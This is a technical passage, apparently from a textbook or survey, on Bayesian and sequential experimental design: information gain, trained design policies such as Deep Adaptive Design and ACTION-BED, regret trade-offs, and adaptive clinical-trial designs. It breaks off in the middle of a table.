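The policies described so far aim at good outcomes or a good final choice, but some experimenters have no final choice to make. For example, a psychologist who asks a participant twenty times whether they would prefer a smaller sum now or a larger sum later wants to know how strongly that person discounts delayed rewards. In 1956 the statistician Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much it reduces uncertainty about the unknown quantities, averaged over its possible results. This idea became the basis of Bayesian experimental design. Since 2021, researchers in that field have trained neural networks in simulation to choose whole sequences of informative experiments.

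Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) give the usual justification for this approach in *ACTION-BED* before criticising it. A rational person's later decisions depend on the data only through the posterior, so an experimenter who doesn't yet know how the data will be used can still try to make the posterior as sharp as possible.

### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a state of knowledge is. Let $\mu$ stand for all the unknown quantities together, and let $p(\mu)$ be the probability of each possible value in state $S$. The entropy in bits is

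$$H(S)=-\sum_{\mu}p(\mu)\log_2 p(\mu).$$

It is zero when one value is certain. For eight equally likely hypotheses it is 3 bits. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. The expected information gain of experiment $x$ is the average drop in entropy,

$$I(S,x)=H(S)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(S')\mid S,x\big],$$

where $S'$ is the state after the result.

Suppose exactly one of eight equally likely hypotheses is true, and a noiseless test shows whether it belongs to a group that the experimenter picks. Testing a group of four leaves four hypotheses whatever the answer, so the entropy falls from 3 bits to 2, a gain of one bit. Testing a group of one identifies the true hypothesis with probability 1/8 and otherwise leaves seven, with an entropy of 2.81 bits, so it gains only 0.54 bits on average. No yes/no test can gain more than one bit on average, and three tests that each halve the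 remaining set always identify the true hypothesis.

Information gain can be a useful guide even when the experimenter only wants to name the true hypothesis. With eight equally likely hypotheses, a guess after one halving test has a 1/4 chance of being right, because four hypotheses remain. A guess after testing a single hypothesis has the same chance, since 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4. A myopic policy based only on this chance would therefore rank the two tests equally. Yet three halving tests always find the true hypothesis, whereas testing one hypothesis at a time gives only an even chance of naming it after three tests. Expected information gain favours halving from the first test.

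### Why the gains add up

Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, proved that the gains add up along a sequence of experiments. For a policy $\pi$ and a budget of $N$,

$$\mathcal{I}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}I(S^n,x^n)\Big]=H(S^0)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(S^N)\big].$$

Each term in the sum is the average drop from one entropy to the next. When the terms are added, every intermediate entropy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last entropies remain.

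The experimenter who asks about one hypothesis at a time gains an average of 0.54, 0.52 and 0.49 bits from three tests, a total of 1.55. The second and third averages include cases where an earlier test has already found the truth, so the later test gains nothing. The total can also be calculated from the entropy that remains after the three tests. With probability 5/8, five hypotheses remain and the entropy is 2.32 bits. Otherwise the truth is known and the entropy is zero. The average final entropy is therefore 1.45 bits, which is 1.55 below the initial 3 bits.

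The rule holds only on average, because a single surprising result can increase uncertainty. If one hypothesis has probability 0.9 and its rival 0.1, a result nine times as likely under the rival makes them equally probable, which raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

Total information depends only on the final state, so it fits Bellman's equation as a terminal utility, with $V_0(S)=-H(S)$. Always choosing the most informative next experiment does not guarantee the largest total, because each experiment also affects how much information later ones can provide. Researchers traditionally used this myopic approach, but in most of the comparisons below it gained less information than policies trained for the whole sequence.

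### Why exact computation fails

For most scientific models, no formula gives the entropy after a result. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) calls the calculation doubly intractable, because the program has to approximate the posterior for each possible result and then average over the results. Planning several experiments ahead nests these averages inside one another. *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Blau, Bonilla and colleagues, 2022) reports that for $N$ experiments and $n$ simulated samples, the error of this nested estimate shrinks only as $n^{-1/(N+1)}$. For ten experiments, halving the error takes $2^{11}$, or 2,048, times as many samples.

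Even the myopic version can be too slow for some uses, because the experimenter has to repeat the calculation after every result. A survey participant, for example, will not wait a couple of minutes between questions. On one of Blau and colleagues' problems, a standard myopic method took 147 seconds to choose each experiment, while a trained network took about an eighth of a millisecond.

### Training a policy in simulation

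Deep Adaptive Design moves nearly all the computation to the time before the first real experiment. The policy is a neural network that takes the history, meaning the experiments so far and their results, and returns the next experiment. Training repeats five steps:

1. The program draws a truth, $\mu_0$, from the prior.
2. The network reads the history, which is empty at first, and chooses an experiment.
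3. The program simulates a result, using $\mu_0$ and random noise, and adds it to the history. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the budget is gone.
4. It scores the complete history by how clearly the results point to $\mu_0$.
5. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the score, then starts again with new truths.

Hedman and colleagues made 50,000 such adjustments for a problem with ten experiments. After training, the experimenter only has to enter each result and read off the next experiment. The network encodes each experiment and its result as a list of numbers, adds the lists, and turns the total into the next choice, without ever receiving a posterior. The total is the same whatever the order of the experiments, which is appropriate when results are independent given the truth. For data such as time series, where order matters, the network has to read the history as a sequence.

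The score in step 4 avoids computing the posterior by comparing the truth with alternatives. The program draws $L$ more values, $\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_L$, from the prior. If $h$ is the complete history, and $p(h\mid\mu)$ the probability of its results if $\mu$ were true, the score is

$$\log\frac{p(h\mid\mu_0)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}p(h\mid\mu_l)} .$$

The score is about zero when the history is as likely under the $L$ alternatives as under the truth, and it reaches its maximum, $\log(L+1)$, when the history is possible only under the truth. The average score over many simulations is a lower bound on the total information gain and approaches it as $L$ grows.

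In the example with eight hypotheses, three halving tests gain exactly 3 bits. With one alternative, the average score is 0.88 bits, because a score that compares two values can't exceed one bit. The average rises to 2.25 bits with seven alternatives and 2.995 with 1,023. Leaving $\mu_0$ out of the average in the denominator gives an upper bound instead. Researchers usually report both bounds, since the true gain lies between them.

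In step 5, the program computes how a small change in each weight would change the score by tracing the effect through the simulated results. This requires a smooth model and experimental settings that vary continuously, such as position or temperature, so this form of the method cannot be used to choose from a list of molecules.

### Learning from rewards

Blau and colleagues removed this restriction by using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns from the rewards they bring. This method uses the value of the score but not its slope, so it also works with discrete choices and with models that are not smooth. Each experiment's reward is the change it makes in the contrastive score. These rewards add up to the final score, so the best policy does not change, but the network gets feedback on every experiment. When Blau and colleagues gave the whole reward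 at the end instead, the lower bound fell on all three of their problems, from 11.73 to 9.79 on the first.

That problem, which later papers reuse, is to locate two hidden sources in a plane. Each measurement gives a noisy reading of their combined signal strength at one point, and the policy chooses the point. In the second problem, a participant compares two baskets of goods on a sliding scale, and the policy chooses the baskets to learn the participant's preferences. In the third, the policy chooses the initial number of prey in an experiment to learn how fast the predators attack and how long they spend on each catch. The table shows lower and upper estimates of the total information gain, and higher is better.

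| Problem | Budget | Deep Adaptive Design | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources | 30 | 10.97 to 12.38 | 11.73 to 12.36 |
| Baskets of goods | 10 | 10.77 to 13.37 | 13.97 to 17.79 |
| Predators and prey | 10 | cannot be used | 4.46 to 4.46 |

Reinforcement learning clearly did better on the baskets problem, where its lower estimate exceeds the other method's upper estimate. Its advantage on the hidden-sources problem is less certain because the ranges overlap. On the prey problem, it did no better than the myopic methods, but it chose each experiment thousands of times faster.

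Blau and colleagues attribute the success on the basket problem to exploration during training. Many pairs of baskets push the participant's answer to one end of the scale, where small changes to the baskets don't affect it, so a network that improves by small steps can get stuck. Deep Adaptive Design proposed only baskets from a narrow range near the centre. Reinforcement learning adds random variation to the choices during training, and its policies used the whole range. This exploration takes computing time but uses none of the experimental budget.

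In 2021, Shen and Huan also published a method for optimising the whole sequence. According to Blau and colleagues, it is a dynamic-programming algorithm that computes explicit posteriors on a grid of values. Such grids soon become too large as the number of unknown quantities grows, which also makes backward induction impractical.

The 2022 reinforcement-learning policy still compares well with recent methods. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests several policies on a ten-question version of the basket problem. The reinforcement-learning policy reached a lower bound of 14.34, compared with 11.52 for Deep Adaptive Design and 9.05 for random questions. ALINE, a 2025 system in which a single network both chooses the experiments and estimates the posterior, reached 13.37.

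Another limitation, identified by Zhao and colleagues, is that each of these policies is tied to the prior used in training. A psychologist who learns something new about the participants must retrain the network to use it. Zhao and colleagues' own system accepts a new prior, or the data from earlier participants, as an additional input. On the basket problem, it scored 13.46 without this input and 13.93 with the answers of five similar participants. The improvement came mostly in the early questions, before the participant's own answers had provided the same information.

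### Retraining during the experiment

A perfectly trained policy would have the best response to every possible history. Real networks have limited capacity and training, so they respond better to some histories than to others. Once some of the experiments have been run, only the history that occurred matters, so Step-DAD uses the time between experiments to retrain the network for it.

Step-DAD relies on the additivity of information. After $\tau$ experiments, the information already gained is fixed, and the best policy for the remaining experiments depends only on the current posterior. Step-DAD therefore runs the original policy for $\tau$ experiments, computes the posterior, and continues training from the network's existing weights, drawing the simulated truths from this posterior instead of the original prior. Hedman and colleagues retrained once in their main tests, but the procedure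 can be repeated as often as time allows.

| Problem | Budget | Retraining after | Deep Adaptive Design | Step-DAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden source | 10 | 6 | 7.04 | 7.76 |
| Money now or later | 20 | 10 | 4.78 | 6.71 |
| Baskets of goods | 10 | 5 | 10.18 | 13.88 |

These figures are lower bounds on the total information gain. The first row has one source instead of two, so it isn't comparable with the earlier results. Hedman and colleagues tested Step-DAD on only 16 simulated histories per problem, because the policy has to be retrained for each one, but the improvements are several times larger than the standard errors.

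Retraining worked best shortly after the middle of the experiment, when the posterior is quite informative about the truth and enough experiments remain to benefit from a better policy. For the questions about money, retraining took only 1,000 adjustments, compared with 100,000 for the original policy. On the one-source problem, about a minute of computing brought a clear improvement. A network with only 10,000 initial adjustments, retrained after more than three measurements, did at least as well as one with 50,000 and no retraining.

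Step-DAD also helped when the experiment ran longer than planned. Hedman and colleagues trained a policy for 20 questions about money and then used it for 40. After the tenth question, the original policy gained a further 2.1 on average, while one retrained after the fifth and tenth questions gained 4.6. Retraining also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the damage from a wrong prior.

A minute between questions may be too long for a survey, but it matters little in a laboratory whose tests take days. The speed of a fully trained network is therefore a minor advantage for a chemist. The main benefit of training is that the policy plans the whole sequence of experiments, and retraining keeps that benefit.

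### Training a network to name the answer

The same kind of training can also be used for best-arm identification. In *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025) train transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to find the true hypothesis in a finite set. In best-arm identification, each hypothesis is that a particular option is best. Their system, In-Context Pure Explorer, is trained on many problems drawn from a prior. It then handles a new problem by taking each result as input as it arrives, with its weights fixed.

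Russo and colleagues derive the training target for a fixed budget from the probability of naming the right hypothesis. After the last test, the best answer is the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, and that probability is the chance of being right. The best policy therefore follows from Bellman's equation with

$$V_0(S)=\max_{j}\,\Pr(\text{hypothesis } j \text{ is true}\mid S)$$

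and no reward before the end. One network learns to estimate the posterior probabilities from partial histories, for which the simulation supplies the correct answers. A second network learns how valuable each possible next test is, using the first network's confidence at the end as its reward. Nobody has to write down the probability model or derive a formula for the posterior, as long as a program can generate example problems.

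In one fixed-budget problem, each option gave the same result every time it was tested, and the budget allowed as many tests as there were options. The best strategy is to test each option once. The system learned to do this without being told and identified the best option almost every time, while the accuracy of the other methods fell sharply as the number of options grew. Because the best strategy is known, this problem is mainly a check that the training works.

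In a second test, the system could uncover 12 of the 36 patches in an image of a handwritten digit before naming the digit. It was more accurate than both random sampling and a bandit method based on a neural network, and its choice of patches varied more from digit to digit than theirs.

Russo and colleagues also trained the system for the version in which the experimenter may stop when sure. The system had to find a hidden number, and each test showed whether a guess was too high or too low. It never needed more than three tests with eight possible numbers, or more than eight tests with 256. It had learned to halve the remaining range, as in the example with eight hypotheses. The method works only with a finite set of possible answers, and Russo and colleagues leave real experiments to future work.

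### Information that changes nothing

The main objection to maximising information is that an experimenter can learn a great deal without making a better decision. Suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely strains of an infection. Drug A cures strains 1 to 7, and drug B cures only strain 8. Without a test, the doctor gives drug A, which works with probability 7/8. One test shows whether the strain is among strains 1 to 4 or strains 5 to 8, and another shows whether it is strain 8.

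| | First four or last four? | Strain 8 or not? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| Chance of a cure after the test | 87.5% | 100% |

The first test gains more information, but most of the strains it tells apart need the same drug. Even if the strain is among the last four, drug A has a 75 per cent chance of working, so the doctor gives it. A second halving test narrows the strain to two and brings the total to two bits, but it still doesn't improve the chance of a cure. If the remaining strains are 7 and 8, each drug has a 50 per cent chance of working, so the doctor gains nothing by switching. A third test would identify the strain. The objection therefore matters most when the budget is too small to learn everything, as the chemist's is.

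One response is to count only information about what matters for the decision. In the example, that is whether the patient has strain 8, and the uncertainty about this has an entropy of 0.54 bits. The test for strain 8 removes all of it, while the halving test removes 0.14 bits.

Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, apply this approach to experiments that look for a few influential factors among many. Twelve factors with two settings each, for example, allow 4,096 combinations. Their training score counts only information about which factors have an effect, and the program averages over effect sizes with an exact formula. In their linear model, once it is known which factors matter, the information about effect sizes depends on the chosen settings and not on the results, so adapting to results doesn't help to learn effect sizes. To use the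 gradient method on factors with two settings, they trained the policy with a smooth approximation. In their tests, the policy improved on a good fixed plan only when there were few runs relative to the number of factors.

Narrowing the target does not fully answer the objection. The halving test still provides 0.14 bits of information about whether the patient has strain 8, although no result of that test would change the choice of drug.

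### Training the experiments and the decision together

Rossa and colleagues therefore train the policy on the decision itself. The experimenter specifies a loss, $\ell(a,\mu)$, for taking action $a$ when the truth is $\mu$. For the infection, the loss could be zero if the drug works and one if it doesn't. The best policy for choosing experiments has the lowest average loss after the final action. Lindley and others had already defined the value of a single experiment this way. If the action is to choose an option, and the loss is minus its true mean, minimising the average loss means maximising the terminal utility that the knowledge gradient also uses.

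Computing this directly would require the posterior after each simulated history, followed by a search for the best action. Rossa and colleagues replace the search with a second network, $\alpha$, which maps the history to an action. They train both networks to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\alpha(h),\mu)\big].$$

In principle, a rule that can give a different action for every history can match the best action for each. In training, the first network chooses the experiments, the second chooses an action, and the program calculates the loss from the known truth and adjusts both networks. Training requires neither a posterior nor a contrastive score.

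Rossa and colleagues also connect the two aims by proving that every loss corresponds to a measure of uncertainty, and that minimising the average loss is equivalent to minimising that uncertainty. Entropy corresponds to the task of stating a probability for every hypothesis, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. Maximising information gain is therefore the right aim for an experimenter who must report a full posterior. For the doctor, the matching measure of uncertainty is the chance that the better drug fails, which is 1/8 both before and after the halving test.

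To compare the methods, Rossa and colleagues trained Deep Adaptive Design and ALINE to maximise information and then gave each a separate network for the final estimate. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimates, so lower is better. In the pendulum problems, the policy applies small forces at the joints and estimates physical properties such as mass and length.

| Problem | Budget | ACTION-BED | Deep Adaptive Design | ALINE |
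|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources | 30 | 0.0055 | 0.056 | 0.0021 |
| Single pendulum | 50 | 0.0060 | 0.0072 | 0.0235 |
| Double pendulum | 50 | 0.00011 | 0.00021 | 0.0011 |

ACTION-BED had the lowest error on both pendulums. ALINE had the lowest error on the hidden sources, but used about two and a half times as much computing. The double pendulum supports the objection most directly. Deep Adaptive Design appears to have gained more information there than ACTION-BED, with a lower bound of 11.37 against 10.73, yet its estimates had nearly twice the error. The difference in information is not conclusive, because the ranges between the lower and upper bounds overlap.

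In another test, the policy could observe five small patches of an image of a handwritten digit before classifying it. ACTION-BED classified 97.4 per cent of new digits correctly. Deep Adaptive Design reached only 81.8 per cent, because it had to maximise information about the whole image, much of which is irrelevant to identifying the digit. A variant that could maximise information about the digit itself reached 95.1 per cent. Targeting the digit therefore removes most of the gap, although the variant also differs in its training method.

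A policy trained for a decision can even gain more information than one trained to maximise information. On the hidden sources, Rossa and colleagues tried a second loss, which still rewards improvements when the error is already small. The resulting policy's information gain had a lower bound of 17.14, compared with 14.83 for ALINE and 12.94 for Deep Adaptive Design. They suggest that the contrastive score partly explains the difference, because it levels off near its maximum and then gives the network little to learn from.

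ACTION-BED requires the experimenter to choose a loss before training. The policy trained on the second loss usually located the sources more precisely, but its mean squared error was five times that of the policy trained on squared error, because it occasionally missed badly. The action network and design policy also depend on each other, and estimates became much worse when Rossa and colleagues paired an action network with a different design policy. A laboratory that later changes its goal can still compute a posterior from its data, but it won't have data from the experiments that would have suited the new goal. If nobody knows in advance how the data will be used, the logarithmic loss is a natural choice, and minimising it is the same as maximising information gain.

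## Whether results during the experiments count, or only the final choice

Many disagreements about how much to explore come from different utilities. Suppose the clinic in the running example can run only one experiment. With the same prior, its best choice depends on the utility. Under cumulative utility, it should use the established treatment, which succeeds with probability 0.55, against 0.50 for the new one. Under terminal utility, it should test the new treatment. If the test succeeds, the estimate for the new treatment rises to 0.667 and the clinic adopts it; otherwise the clinic adopts the established one. The adopted treatment then has an expected success rate of 0.608, compared with 0.55 if the clinic tests the established treatment instead.

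Most real cases lie between these two utilities. Suppose $M$ more patients will get whichever treatment the clinic adopts, and their outcomes count as much as those in the trial. Bellman's equation covers this case if the clinic counts the result $W$ of every test and sets $V_0(S)$ to $M$ times the highest posterior mean. Setting $M=0$ gives cumulative utility, and a very large $M$ gives terminal utility. The cumulative version of the knowledge gradient needs only one change, replacing the multiplier $R$ with $R+M$. The exact solution for a trial of four patients is as follows.

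| Patients after the trial | The clinic gives up on the new treatment if it fails on | Expected successes in the trial | Expected success rate of the adopted treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the first or the second patient | 2.342 | 0.618 |
| 1 to 19 | the first patient, or the second and third | 2.338 | 0.624 |
| 20 or more | any two of the first three | 2.225 | 0.630 |

The clinic explores more as $M$ grows, although its beliefs are the same in every row. Even with a million later patients, it stops testing after two early failures, because no further result could change its choice.

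Jacko traces a similar difference through the history of the field. Researchers following Robbins prioritize identifying the better option in the long run over any results along the way. Those following Berry or Gittins balance learning against good outcomes, and the budget or the discount factor determines how much weight each gets.

The appropriate utility depends on who bears the loss from a bad result. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial for a severe disease, where every wrong treatment harms a patient, with a cosmetics company's test of skin creams, where a poor formula costs no more to test than a good one. Reyes and Powell argue that laboratory scientists also like to see some successes along the way, even though their experiments may seem closer to the cosmetics tests.

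### Promising options under terminal utility

Under terminal utility, only the final choice counts, so the reward $W$ for results during the experiments drops out of Bellman's equation. It still makes sense to test promising options more than poor ones, because a test is useful only if it can change the final choice.

Suppose three options have estimated means of 10, 9.5 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. One test of either of the first two options improves the final choice by 0.10 on average, while a test of the third improves it by about a billionth. If only the final choice counts, an experimenter with one test left should therefore ignore the third option and can test either of the others. Under cumulative utility, testing the first option is better, because both tests improve the final choice equally and the first is expected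 to give the better result.

Both utilities therefore lead to more tests of good options, but a policy designed only to improve the final choice divides the tests more evenly between the leading option and those closest to it.

### The conflict between cumulative and simple regret

Bubeck and colleagues showed that a policy cannot do as well as possible on both measures. They judge the final choice by its simple regret, which is the amount by which the true mean of the chosen option $\hat x$ falls short of the best:

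$$r_N=\max_x\mu_x-\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{\hat x}\big].$$

Simple regret, like cumulative regret, is defined for fixed true means. A nearly optimal final choice has only a small simple regret, but it still counts fully toward the error probability in best-arm identification.

Low cumulative regret guarantees a fairly good final choice. If the experimenter picks the final option at random, giving each option a probability equal to its share of the tests, the simple regret equals the cumulative regret divided by $N$. A policy whose cumulative regret grows like $\ln N$ can therefore have a simple regret of order $(\ln N)/N$ or less.

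The theorem limits how much further the simple regret can fall. Suppose a policy keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times $\varepsilon(N)$ on every problem with yes/no results, where the constant may depend on the problem. Take any three or more success rates, all different and all below one, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best two. Then there is some way of assigning these rates to the options for which

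$$r_N\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(N)},$$

where $D$ is a constant that depends on the rates. The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger this lower limit. A survey of the field, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), shortens the result to $r_N\ge\exp(-C R_N)$ for some constant $C$.

The theorem refers to "some way of assigning" the rates because a policy that always chooses option 1 can be right by luck.

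For the upper confidence bound policies, $\varepsilon(N)$ is $\ln N$, so the lower limit becomes a power of $N$. Under equal allocation, cumulative regret grows in proportion to $N$, but simple regret falls exponentially. In the table, $\alpha$ replaces the 2 in the bonus of UCB1.

| How the policy allocates tests | Final choice | Cumulative regret | Simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | Highest average | grows like $N$ | falls exponentially in $N$ |
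| Upper confidence bounds | Most tested option | grows like $\alpha\ln N$ | falls at least as fast as $N^{-2(\alpha-1)}$ |

The second row shows the trade-off within a single family of policies. With a larger bonus, a policy tests poor options more often, which worsens its guarantee for cumulative regret but improves the one for simple regret.

The proof considers runs in which the best option and the worst one have both failed every time. A policy with low cumulative regret must soon stop testing an option that only fails, because on another problem that option really would be useless. It gives such an option only about $c\ln N$ tests, for some constant $c$. If the best option has a success rate of 0.7, the chance that it fails every one of those tests is

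$$0.3^{\,c\ln N}=N^{-1.2c}.$$

In such a run nothing distinguishes the best option from the worst. The policy may pick a third option, and if it picks one of these two, it is wrong for at least one way of assigning the rates. A policy with low regret therefore leaves apparently poor options almost untested, and occasionally one of them is the best. Raising the budget from 100 to 10,000 only doubles $\ln N$, so the policy runs only about twice as many tests on such an option before dropping it, while equal allocation runs a hundred times as many on every option.

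The theorem is less relevant at realistic budgets than it seems. Bubeck and colleagues say that it should be read as a result for large $N$ only. With 20 options and 200 tests, for example, equal allocation gives each option ten tests, even though many options look hopeless before then. Upper confidence bounds soon concentrate on the better ones. In their simulations with 20 options, upper confidence bounds led to better final choices at moderate budgets. They never saw equal allocation overtake, because the simple regret was too small to measure at the budgets where that would happen.

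The difference in rates also depends on holding the problem fixed while the budget grows. If the gaps can instead be whatever size is worst for each budget, the guarantee for equal allocation is of order $\sqrt{K\ln K/N}$ and the one for upper confidence bounds is of order $\sqrt{K\ln N/N}$. No policy can do better than order $\sqrt{K/N}$. The two methods therefore have similar guarantees on the hardest problems, and the theorem does not show that a laboratory with 50 tests that cares only about the final choice should test everything equally.

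### How long a test phase should last

Many organisations test first and then commit to one option. Cheng (2003), in *Choosing sample size for a clinical trial using decision analysis*, studies how large each stage should be with two treatments and a fixed total number of patients. In the simplest version, the first stage tests both treatments on equal numbers of patients, and everyone else gets the one that did better.

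With flat priors, the best length can be worked out by hand. Let $T$ be the total number of patients and $m$ the number who test each treatment. The test patients have an average success rate of one half, so they contribute $m$ successes. Averaged over the possible results, the treatment that wins the test has a success rate of $\tfrac23-\tfrac{1}{6(m+1)}$. The expected total is therefore

$$m+(T-2m)\left(\frac23-\frac{1}{6(m+1)}\right).$$

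Each extra pair of test patients costs about a third of a success, because two patients on the better treatment would have had 4/3 successes on average instead of one. The loss from adopting the wrong treatment is roughly $T/(6m)$. The cost of testing rises in proportion to $m$ and the loss from mistakes falls in proportion to $1/m$, so the best $m$ grows with the square root of $T$. The exact maximum is at

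$$2m=\sqrt{2(T+2)}-2,$$

which is close to $\sqrt{2T}$ when $T$ is large. For 200 patients, $\sqrt{2T}$ is 20 and the exact answer is 18.

| Patients testing each treatment | Success rate of the adopted treatment | Expected successes among all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.583 | 116.5 |
| 9 | 0.650 | 127.3 |
| 10 | 0.652 | 127.3 |
| 25 | 0.660 | 124.0 |
| 50 | 0.663 | 116.3 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 100.0 |

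The success rate of the adopted treatment rises all the way down the table, so someone who only cares about the final choice would keep testing. If results for all 200 patients count, testing 50 patients per treatment is slightly worse than testing one per treatment. Knowing the better treatment from the start would give 133.3 successes.

The share of patients in the test phase shrinks as the population grows, from 9 per cent in a population of 200 to 1 per cent in one of 20,000. Designers of conventional trials ignore the population size and choose a sample that is likely to detect a difference of a given magnitude. One common calculation gives 148 patients for distinguishing a success rate of 0.5 from one of 0.3. Under the square-root rule, a test phase of that size would suit a population of about 11,000. Flat priors make large, easily detected differences between treatments common, so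 a prior that gives more weight to small differences would call for a longer test phase.

Stallard (2016) calls the number of people who stand to benefit the "patient horizon" and notes that for over 50 years authors have proposed basing trial sizes on it. Trial designers have very rarely done so.

### Successes, power and bias in a simulated trial

Villar and colleagues measured what patients and researchers would each gain or lose from different designs. They simulated 10,000 trials of 148 patients, in which the control treatment succeeded with probability 0.3 and the new one with probability 0.5. They chose this size so that equal randomisation would have at least an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference when there is one (its statistical power), with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. They did not include the exact optimum, but the two index rules come close to it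 under cumulative utility.

| Design | Expected successes | Patients on the better treatment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 59.2 | 50% | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 64.9 | 69% | 80% |
| Upper confidence bounds | 66.0 | 72% | 80% |
| Pure exploitation | 67.8 | 78% | 23% |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 86% | 36% |
| Whittle index | 70.7 | 88% | 28% |
| Best treatment for everyone | 74.0 | 100% | – |

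The index rules add about 11 successes to the 59 from equal randomisation but lose more than half of the power. Under the Whittle index, only 16 patients on average get the control treatment, so the control's success rate remains very uncertain. If the split were fixed at 16 and 132, the standard error of the difference would be about one and a half times as large as with an even split, and the power would fall to around 50 per cent. The actual power is even lower because the split depends on the results, and an index rule can permanently stop using a treatment as soon as the other one does better.

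The index rules can choose well despite their low power. The Gittins design settled on the wrong treatment in 0.35 per cent of trials, the Whittle design in 3 per cent and pure exploitation in 17 per cent. Under equal randomisation, by a normal approximation, the worse treatment would have the higher observed success rate in about 0.6 per cent of trials. The Gittins design therefore does well under both cumulative and terminal utility. It does not produce evidence that would convince a sceptic, but neither utility rewards such evidence.

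The index designs also bias the estimates. If a treatment has bad luck early on, the rule stops using it, and its observed success rate stays low. A treatment that has good luck early on stays in use, and results from further patients bring its rate back down. Under the Gittins index, the observed rates averaged 0.23 and 0.50, although the true ones were 0.3 and 0.5. The trial would therefore overstate the benefit of the new treatment by about a third. Under the Whittle index, it would overstate it by 44 per cent.

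### The dispute over equal randomisation

Villar and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet used a bandit model to run a clinical trial, although such trials had motivated the theory from the start. They quoted the statistician Armitage, who suggested in 1985 that "either the theoreticians have got hold of the wrong problem" or the people running trials were culpably unaware of the theory.

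The main arguments for equal randomisation are power and unbiased estimates, but equal randomisation also protects a trial against changes in the kind of patients who enrol. If later patients are healthier and mostly get one treatment, that treatment will look better than it is. Under a deterministic index rule, a doctor or sponsor who knows which treatment comes next could select patients to suit it. Index rules, like the exact solution, also need immediate results.

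How much the loss of power matters depends on how doctors use the trial's results. If they will adopt the new treatment only after a significant difference, the chance of adoption is 81 per cent with equal randomisation and 36 per cent with the Gittins design. The new treatment produces 0.2 more successes per patient, so the higher chance of adoption is worth 0.089 successes per future patient. After about 124 future patients, this makes up for the 11 successes that equal randomisation loses during the trial. If doctors will instead adopt whichever treatment looks better, the two designs lead to nearly the same choices, and equal randomisation gains almost nothing in return for the 11 lost successes.

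Berry, a leading advocate of adaptive trials, said in an interview quoted by Villar and colleagues that people attack the assumption that a trial should treat its own patients effectively. The case for that assumption is strongest when the disease is rare, because the trial may then include a large share of all patients. Villar and colleagues simulated such a trial with 80 patients and four treatments, whose success rates ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. Equal randomisation had a power of only 30 per cent, so there was little power to lose by using another design. The Whittle index gave 42.7 successes, compared with 36.0 under equal randomisation.

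Jacko cites a 2016 article in which Berry and Esserman argue that letting the data guide treatment makes ethical, scientific and economic sense in certain trials. Jacko also reports that by 2019 a growing number of trials were using bandit-based designs, mainly in cancers where genetic markers divide patients into small groups.

With more than two treatments, a design can do better than equal randomisation both in the results during the experiments and in the final choice. Villar and colleagues also simulated a trial with 423 patients and four treatments. One treatment succeeded with probability 0.5, and the other three, including the control, succeeded with probability 0.3.

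| Design | Expected successes | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 148.0 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 172.2 | 88% |
| Controlled Gittins | 182.1 | 93% |
| Gittins index | 198.3 | 43% |

Equal randomisation assigns half of the patients to the two new treatments that don't work. Thompson sampling moves many of them to the best treatment and keeps the control group about the same size, which makes the comparison between the best treatment and the control more precise. Controlled Gittins, which Villar and colleagues designed for this purpose, gives every fourth patient the control treatment and uses the Gittins index to allocate the rest. A trial that must also estimate how bad the failed treatments are has a third goal, closer to information gain, and would need to keep testing them.

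### Policies that serve both goals

Companies that test versions of a website face the same problem when they run a bandit policy for a while and then settle on one version. Several of these companies use Thompson sampling. Qin and Russo (2024) point out in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* that this method is slow to reach the point of settling on a version because, like other policies with low regret, it soon tests almost only the leading option.

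Their model has a population of $P$ people and an experimenter who can stop at any time and give everyone left the same option. The cost to minimise is

$$c\times(\text{expected length of the experiment})+(\text{total regret over the whole population}).$$

The number $c$ is the cost of running the experiment for one more person. The problem becomes cumulative regret minimisation when $c$ is very small and best-arm identification when $c$ is very large.

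Qin and Russo found the best possible policies for very large populations. These policies stop after a number of tests proportional to $\ln P$, and they adopt the wrong option so rarely that mistakes after the experiment add almost nothing to the cost. For any value of $c$, the evidence against each inferior option should build up at the same rate, as it does for the static oracle. Only $\beta$, the share of tests that goes to the best option, depends on $c$.

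With two options whose means differ by $\Delta$, the better option should get $\sqrt{(c+\Delta)/c}$ times as many tests as the other. Its share of the tests is 59 per cent if $c$ equals $\Delta$ and 91 per cent if $c$ is a hundredth of $\Delta$.

The trade-off can be calculated for two options with equal normal noise, where a fraction $\beta$ of the tests goes to the better option. Evidence builds up in proportion to $\beta(1-\beta)$, so the length of the experiment is proportional to $1/(\beta(1-\beta))$. Only tests of the worse option, a fraction $1-\beta$ of the total, cause regret, so the regret is proportional to $1/\beta$.

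| Share of tests for the best option | Length, relative to the shortest possible | Regret, relative to the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
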